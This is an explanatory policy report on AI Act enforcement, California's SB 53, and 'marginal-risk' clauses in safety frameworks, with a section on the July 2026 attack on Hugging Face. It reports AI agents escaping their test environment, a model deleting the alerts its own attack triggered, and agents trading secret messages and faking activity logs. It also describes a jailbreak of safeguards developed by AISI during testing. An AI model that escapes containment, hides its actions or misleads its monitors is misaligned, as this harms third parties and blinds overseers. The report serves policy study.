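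European companies also distribute models from such developers. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its customers in August 2026. Z.ai, which is based in Beijing, would normally remain the provider and bear the provider's duties, but if the Commission required Z.ai to recall the model, Mistral might well stop offering it.

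### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, and any open-weight models among them will be at least two years old by then. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

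On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before possible formal investigations and cites a spokesman as saying that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

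The Commission did not identify the recipients, and none of these reports names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral. Some of these developers may have received letters, since the requests went to companies in Asia and Europe. A letter would not show that the Commission considers a company's models a systemic risk, because the copyright duties apply to all general-purpose models. A company that received no letter was not necessarily overlooked. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some developers.

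Chinese developers may require more of the regulator's attention than companies that signed the Code. A copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Mistral as a signatory and says Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so, and the guidelines warn that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office has limited staff for this work, with 40 of its 140 staff members working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

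Outsiders can supply some of the information that open-weight developers cannot collect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes one channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report its provider, and another for whistleblowers inside AI companies. A business running an open-weight model on its own servers may discover a fault long before the developer hears of it.

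### Mistral Large 4

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, just over three weeks after offering a preview through its own service. In between, it tested the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Cybernews reports that the outside testers were to get a version with fewer safety restrictions, which better shows what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. A Mistral executive also said that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment and that the company had stopped it.

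Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks in its own tests, which do not cover retrained copies. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* reports that Mistral strengthened the public version's protections and restricted a variant specialised in breaking into systems to selected partners, who must pass checks and accept contractual limits. An open-weight developer can still restrict access to its most dangerous version, as long as others cannot cheaply recreate it from the public one.

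Article 55 calls for these kinds of precaution before release, but it is not publicly known whether the law required Mistral to take them. news.at found nothing in the company's documents stating how Large 4 is classified under the AI Act. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* labels the previous model a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. Large 4 could be above or below the threshold of 10^25 operations, depending on how much text Mistral used to train it. The company may have notified the Commission, contested the presumption or concluded that the model was below the threshold.

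## Clauses that relax safeguards when a rival releases without them

Both laws rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Some of those frameworks let the developer relax its safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. An open-weight release from a company that the laws barely regulate could therefore loosen the duties of a company they do cover.

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023 or the company's own previous model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied frameworks that use a competitor's model instead. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six made this comparison openly or by implication: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google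 DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper did not list xAI, which also had a framework.

### What the clauses allow

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of dangerous capability. If another developer builds or releases a model with high capability in one of them and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the situation had changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has published its weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

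The clause in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework mainly concerns the theft of model weights. It lets the company lower its security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. An earlier version said that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that sentence but still argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry uses them.

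Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, Meta could conclude that its own model never reaches the threshold, so it would have no safeguard to relax. Microsoft's framework likewise measures what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models.

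| Framework | What triggers the clause | Who decides | What the company must publish | What may fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model lacks comparable safeguards | The clause names nobody | The adjustment; it must also share evidence that it remains more protective | Safeguards in that area of capability |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other models | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; also the board and a separate trust if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with competitors and its part in the decision | Industry-wide recommendations that go beyond Anthropic's own plans |
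| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | The clause names nobody | The clause requires nothing | Security of the weights |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | The definition names nobody | The definition requires nothing | Whatever the critical threshold would have required |

### Anthropic's lead condition

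Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which contains this clause, still opens by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

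In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delaying development or deployment until it can make a strong case for safety in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
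- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is probably the reason. A model doesn't qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

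An open-weight follower four months behind could end the lead that the first commitment depends on, although another closed developer would probably end it sooner. The follower matters more to the second commitment, which applies only if every competitor at that level has good safety. If even one developer published an open-weight model at that level without a convincing safety case, the second commitment would no longer bind Anthropic.

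The rewritten policy may leave Anthropic less room to relax safeguards against less advanced dangers. Where a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever other companies do. These include classifiers, separate AI filters that check requests and answers. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could have lowered its protections after a rival released a model without them.

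*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others did not follow, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In a LessWrong discussion of the new policy, a commenter replied that the old text had been clear and that making it conditional was a massive change. The old policy committed Anthropic to a delay unless it had a reason to use an exception, whereas the new one commits it to a delay only if there is clear evidence about its competitors.

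### Lowering a duty under SB 53

Because SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the developer, a company can lawfully respond to an equivalent open-weight model in two ways. If its framework already contains a marginal-risk clause, the company can lower a safeguard and still comply with the framework. Because the framework's text has not changed, the duty to justify a material change within 30 days may never apply. If the framework has no such clause, the company can amend it and publish its reasons. SB 53 sets no standard for those reasons, and the change can take effect before the public sees it.

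*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) still requires the company to be truthful about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about what a rival's model can do would probably be lawful. The company would also have to keep assessing the danger, because the act's exclusion for public information doesn't cover help available only from another AI model.

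OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's lead condition are both in voluntary policies, so they may fall outside what California enforces. For SB 53, OpenAI has designated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which contains no marginal-risk clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model until safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In biology and chemistry, it measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, so a new open-weight model can't make OpenAI's model look less dangerous on that scale.

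But OpenAI still judges which safeguards make the risk acceptable, and OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. If OpenAI used the older framework's clause to remove a filter, California would have to show that removing it broke the more general promise in the newer document. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks, so it could break the lead condition without necessarily breaking the law.

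### What the EU Code allows

Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as apparently allowing companies to make comparisons with open models for security measures (Commitment 6). The reasoning, which resembles Google DeepMind's, is that thieves gain little by stealing weights no better than those they can download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may make the same comparison for safety measures such as filters against misuse (Commitment 5).

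Another provision of the Code concerns models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Its purpose is to avoid repeated work, although it sounds like a marginal-risk clause. OpenAI, for example, decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and lists this provision as one reason an update may be unnecessary. A rival's unsafe model would be a poor basis for using the provision, because a new model could be just as safe as the rival's and still be unsafe.

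A signatory could therefore probably cite an equivalent open-weight model to justify weaker protection against theft. It could drop a filter against misuse only if it persuaded the regulator that the remaining risk was acceptable, or that the danger was no longer specific to the most advanced models and so no longer a systemic risk under the Act.

### The case for relaxing

If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard may no longer protect anyone, but the developer still pays for it. OpenAI says in its framework that a rival's release without safeguards would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also fear a competitive disadvantage, though no company says so in its framework.

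Anthropic makes a different argument. If careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for the industry, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument could justify continuing even if Anthropic's own model added substantially to the total risk.

Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the state of the art. This holds newcomers to good existing practice, whereas the AI clauses let a careful company relax its safeguards towards those of a careless rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

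### The case against relaxing

A company using such a clause has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards will not raise total risk. Developers find it hard to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Comparing a model with a rival's adds more room for error. For example, a company that relied on Kimi K3's general score could have dropped its protection against serious browser attacks, even though K3 failed to build such attacks when tested.

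A developer's safeguards may still prevent harm even if a rival has released an equally capable model without them. Williams and colleagues point out that criminals may not know about the rival's model, may find it difficult to run, or may gain something from using both models. Suppose 40 people who want help with an attack know about an open-weight model and can run it, and another 30 would only try a famous closed service. If that service drops its filters, the number who get help rises from 40 to 70.

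The earlier worked example assumed that an access limit prevents no harm once an open-weight model appears. If the limit still prevented 10% of the harm, it would prevent one unit a month, or 24 units over the next two years. That is three-quarters of the 32 units it prevented during the four-month lead.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is much weaker for accidents. A model that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people as more people use it, and a rival model's bad advice doesn't make the first model safer. The risk of losing control also grows with each unsafe model. If one has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the total. Anthropic's lead condition applies to models for which loss of control is one of the main concerns, so the condition has to be justified by the argument about who leads the industry.

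Repeated exceptions could also lower standards throughout the industry. If five companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, the total rises by 28%. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above the rival's level slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because every company could make the same promise and still end up just above the weakest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of such "risk creep".

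If most companies adopt marginal-risk clauses, the law could reinforce that lower standard. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, so legislators may come to treat the clauses as normal.

Liability may discourage companies from using the clauses. A company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later removed it would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In some asbestos cases, courts have held each employer liable even though exposure at the other workplaces would have made the worker ill anyway. Williams and colleagues raise this as a possibility for AI developers but do not provide a full legal analysis.

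### Whether any company has used a clause

Williams and colleagues' review, Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's governance framework document no use of such a clause. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so the public should find out. Meta could apply its definition in an ordinary risk assessment without anyone outside the company noticing.

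In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down without citing the lead condition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay proactive and said it was not a response to a safety or security risk. Anthropic (2026) has stated explicitly since April that it may pause whenever it sees fit.

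Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. But Anthropic's delay shows that a developer with a conditional commitment may still slow down when it doesn't believe a particular danger requires it. Because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

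## What disclosures have told governments

The main argument for these laws is that governments can prepare for a dangerous capability if the developers who reach it first disclose it. Hacking is the best test of this argument so far. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI warned that its newest coding model might be able to automate serious cyberattacks. An open-weight model matched February's closed models on short hacking tasks about four months later, so the warning came early enough to be useful. But OpenAI had issued a similar warning before SB 53 took effect, and governments learned the most from tests that the act does not require.

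### How the information travels

Disclosures under SB 53 include published safety frameworks, transparency reports, and the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Separately, some companies let government institutes test their models before release.

The public cannot see the internal summaries. According to AGORA's copy of the act, California's public records law does not apply to them, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the act does not mention forwarding the summaries. An alarming summary could therefore never reach the people who protect infrastructure such as power stations.

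The act also allows the most important warnings to come late. Suppose a developer finds in January that an unreleased model can attack industrial control systems, and plans to release it in March. The finding is not a critical safety incident, so the developer does not have to report it in January. Its next internal summary would cover harm the model might cause while the company is using it, but need not cover what criminals might do with it later. The act first requires the company to disclose that later risk in the transparency report, which it can publish on release day. If an open-weight equivalent follows four months after release, the law guarantees only four months' notice.

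The EU requires developers to give notice of large training runs, which can alert the Commission sooner, but the amount of compute does not show what the finished model can do.

### What developers published anyway

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. The major American developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to maintain and follow safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, credits only "a few" developers, such as Anthropic, with following these practices, and names xAI as a company that critics had faulted for publishing too little about its safety testing. The law probably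 affects companies like xAI most, along with any developer that would otherwise stop publishing when doing so became inconvenient.

It is unclear whether the act required OpenAI's warning in February, because OpenAI may have trained the model with fewer operations than the act's threshold of 10^26, as Epoch AI estimates it did for GPT-5. But when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law with the February model, the company said it had complied and did not claim that the model was exempt.

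OpenAI's earlier behaviour is the best guide to what it would have done without the law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but OpenAI had already said in November 2025, in its safety report for the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected its models to reach its "High" level of hacking capability "in the near future".

### The warning about hacking

OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from operating on a large scale. A model could do this by automating entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was the first to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

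The test results in the card show why OpenAI was unsure. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 of 15 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one simulation it found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to delete the alerts its own attack had triggered, and then completed the task. But the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt the attacks. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it did better than its predecessor at attacking networks (86% against 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

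The timeline below compares this warning with the later tests of open-weight models by the government institutes AISI and CAISI.

| Date | Event | Days from OpenAI's High rating |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI predicts that its models will soon be High | 67 to 96 before |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 0 |
| April 2026 | AISI finds that Claude Mythos Preview is one of the largest jumps in hacking skill it has recorded | 55 to 84 after |
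| June 2026 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which matches Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, on AISI's short hacking tasks | 116 to 145 after |
| Late July 2026 | AISI and CAISI find that Kimi K3 completes a long simulated attack once in ten attempts, but builds none of the most serious browser attacks | About 169 after |

June is an approximate end date because neither institute compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex directly. It is also the earliest plausible one, since GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous year, in the long simulated attack, which is closer to what OpenAI means by High. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months on hacking, as Epoch AI's later comparison found, an equivalent of GPT-5.3-Codex would be expected between early August and early September, 181 to 212 days after the warning.

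OpenAI's prediction in November gave defenders at least two more months of warning. They had between 183 and 241 days from that prediction until GLM-5.2 appeared. A forecast is less certain than a test result, but it is enough reason to start work that would be useful anyway, such as replacing software that no longer gets security updates.

The warning about Mythos Preview was more serious and had not expired by late July, 85 to 114 days after AISI's evaluation. Kimi K3 still failed at that point to build the browser attacks that the strongest closed models could. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, but that date is an extrapolation.

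### What governments did with the time

The most useful government work began before GPT-5.3-Codex was on sale, when OpenAI gave CAISI early access. CAISI used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed software, aiming to disclose them responsibly so they could be patched. It was still getting new results after tens of hours of analysis. This is the adaptation buffer working as Toner hoped, because an attacker who later gets an equally capable open-weight model cannot exploit a bug that customers have already patched.

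AISI also had early access and tested the safeguards. In about 10 hours, it developed a single message that could get the model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. With up to 200 tries per request, the message worked on 78% of the examples OpenAI supplied. The test exposed a weakness for OpenAI to fix and showed the British government how well the safeguards protected against a determined attacker.

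The US government responded to Mythos mainly by restricting it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access. The White House feared that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Transformer points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no defined threshold for doing so. The government's June order against Mythos and Fable went further.

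Restrictions like these can delay misuse, but they do not fix any vulnerabilities before an equivalent open-weight model arrives, and they can keep the model from people who would use it to fix them. OpenAI said in February that such capabilities would "diffuse rapidly across the ecosystem" and that supporting defenders would become centrally important. It offered its automated security researcher, Aardvark, free to some open-source projects, and set up a programme that gives verified security professionals fuller access.

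Because the internal summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they prompted California to do anything. They evidently did not contain everything Attorney General Rob Bonta wanted to know, since he had to subpoena OpenAI for information when he investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges in its complaint that the company replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested that claim. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one.

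### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's February release also led to an allegation that could have become the first test of SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by models rated High in cybersecurity, such as deceiving their developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Such a release would have violated SB 53 if the law made the framework binding.

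OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and the company's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it.

This reply is weakest where OpenAI's own system card contradicts it. There, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which would not have been an adequate safeguard for internal deployment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy when a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had sponsored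 the bill, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the allegation appears to have followed. It is also unclear which document the law would have enforced. Nolan's February article described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding, but in July *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) called the same framework voluntary. OpenAI did not publish the governance framework it now uses for SB 53 until May, three months after the release.

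The Hugging Face attack revived the argument, because the models involved reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the models' autonomy was clear. That was a fair question about the newer models, but the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said does not assess loss of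 control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements.

If the accusation is right, the omission matters more than the possible fine, because California would have received no published rating for the danger that the July attack had just demonstrated. Bonta sued OpenAI over that attack in November under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The reported claims do not include a breach of SB 53. OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen the act, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

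Without published commitments, nobody outside OpenAI could have made either accusation. Disclosure let outsiders check those commitments, but it did not make anyone responsible for deciding what a commitment meant before the model went on sale.

### How complete and comparable the documents are

Few people outside the companies have systematically checked the frameworks. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited. The Midas Project has collected the most detailed cases, but it campaigns for stricter rules, so its interpretations warrant as much caution as the companies' replies.

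Its cases show how hard it is to compare one developer with another. xAI's framework from August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the rule did not apply to coding models. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google upgraded a mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the upgrade, and later that it had done additional ones. Governments cannot easily rank the two companies on safety, because xAI narrowed its numerical limit after setting it and Google decides for itself what counts as a "material increase".

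SB 53 may have made Anthropic's framework less informative. Gallagher describes the company's separate compliance document for the law as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic follows the document without learning much about how safe its models are.

Stricter consequences can make disclosures less reliable too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its promise to slow down at certain thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a law that stopped a release whenever a developer reported a danger would create the same pressure. OpenAI's case is more mixed, because it reported a High rating it could not confirm but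 then read its framework as requiring fewer safeguards than its critics did.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticises SB 53's reliance on disclosure. The act requires developers to describe what they do, but not to show that it works. It does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe tests or prohibit the release of a model that fails them. The essay rates the act against four principles of AI oversight, giving it two out of five each for governance, safety and accountability, and one out of five for its treatment of data. It argues that disclosure changes behaviour only when combined with performance standards and real enforcement, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

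The reply comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Tran writes that it called for "targeted interventions" to balance AI's benefits against its risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and the act's findings credit the group with "sound principles". The findings argue that the public would trust AI more if companies shared their research on its effects. They add that voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient, so the law should require them, and that incident reports would tell the government about new dangers in time to respond.

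The two sides are partly discussing different purposes of disclosure. The failures of 2008 and of nutrition labels are evidence that disclosure may not make companies or consumers behave better. They are weaker evidence against disclosure as a warning to third parties, which can work even if the developer changes nothing. A utility, for example, needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do.

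But Stanford's point about standards also weakens the case for warnings. SB 53 lets each company choose its own dangers, tests and thresholds, whereas nutrition labels list the same nutrients in the same units. A government reading several reports may therefore be unable to tell whether a capability is spreading or one developer tested more thoroughly. Brookings asks whether the reports will become boilerplate, and the missing risk tiers suggest that this could depend on enforcement.

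### A system built for warnings

SB 53's channels were designed for several purposes. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a channel specifically for warnings about dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both protection and harm. Their proposal resembles the way security researchers privately report a software flaw to those who can fix it. A central coordinator would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass the important reports to defenders, who would analyse them further and respond.

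| Step | Coordinated disclosure | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to report | Evidence of a dangerous capability | A release, a critical safety incident, or an assessment of risks from internal use |
| Who reports | Developers and others who find such evidence | Developers; the public can also report incidents, and employees can report dangers |
| Who receives it | A central coordinator | The public, the Office of Emergency Services or, for whistleblowers, other authorities |
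| What follows | The coordinator passes important reports to defenders | The office reviews incident reports and may forward them |

Under such a system, OpenAI could have reported GPT-5.3-Codex as soon as its test results crossed the company's thresholds, without waiting for the release. The coordinator could then have contacted the agencies and software companies best placed to act. CAISI's early testing partly served this purpose, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to allow it.

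A private channel could also carry details that should not appear in a public report. OpenAI left information that might help attackers out of its system card, and SB 53 permits redactions for the same reason. The operator of a vulnerable system may need those same details, but SB 53 does not require anyone to pass them on, or require the Office of Emergency Services to warn the operator.

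## What incident reporting has brought out

SB 53's incident reports are meant to show California what has already gone wrong, so they don't depend on forecasts of what attackers will soon be able to do. The first serious test of the reporting duty came in July 2026, when AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task on its own, escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The attack is still the best evidence that rules for leading developers can matter no matter how closely open-weight models follow, because the harm came from OpenAI's own testing.

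### Who found the attack and who disclosed it

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on the weekend of 11 July, and the company discovered the attack itself. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

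OpenAI took several more days to recognise its own agents. The programmer Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI itself had caused it. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

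The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

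Most of the detail comes from that report and from a separate one by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. OpenAI limited what they could examine. The San Francisco news site Mission Local says they could look only at 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the period began on 7 July. Both periods leave out May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report therefore gives little basis for judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier, though it describes the agents' behaviour in detail.

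### Which kind of critical safety incident it could be

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Stolen credentials, data and code, with no known losses near $1 billion | No |
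| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

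In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through each condition of the fourth kind. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They found it harder to argue that a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

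The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. METR and Redwood published their findings about the faked logs on 26 August, after Arnold and Llerena's article. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local does not mention any later reassessment by the office.

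Some coverage makes SB 53's exclusion for tests sound broader than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Under the act, the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, and only if the developer designed the test to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion probably does not apply. It is still unclear whether the attack showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

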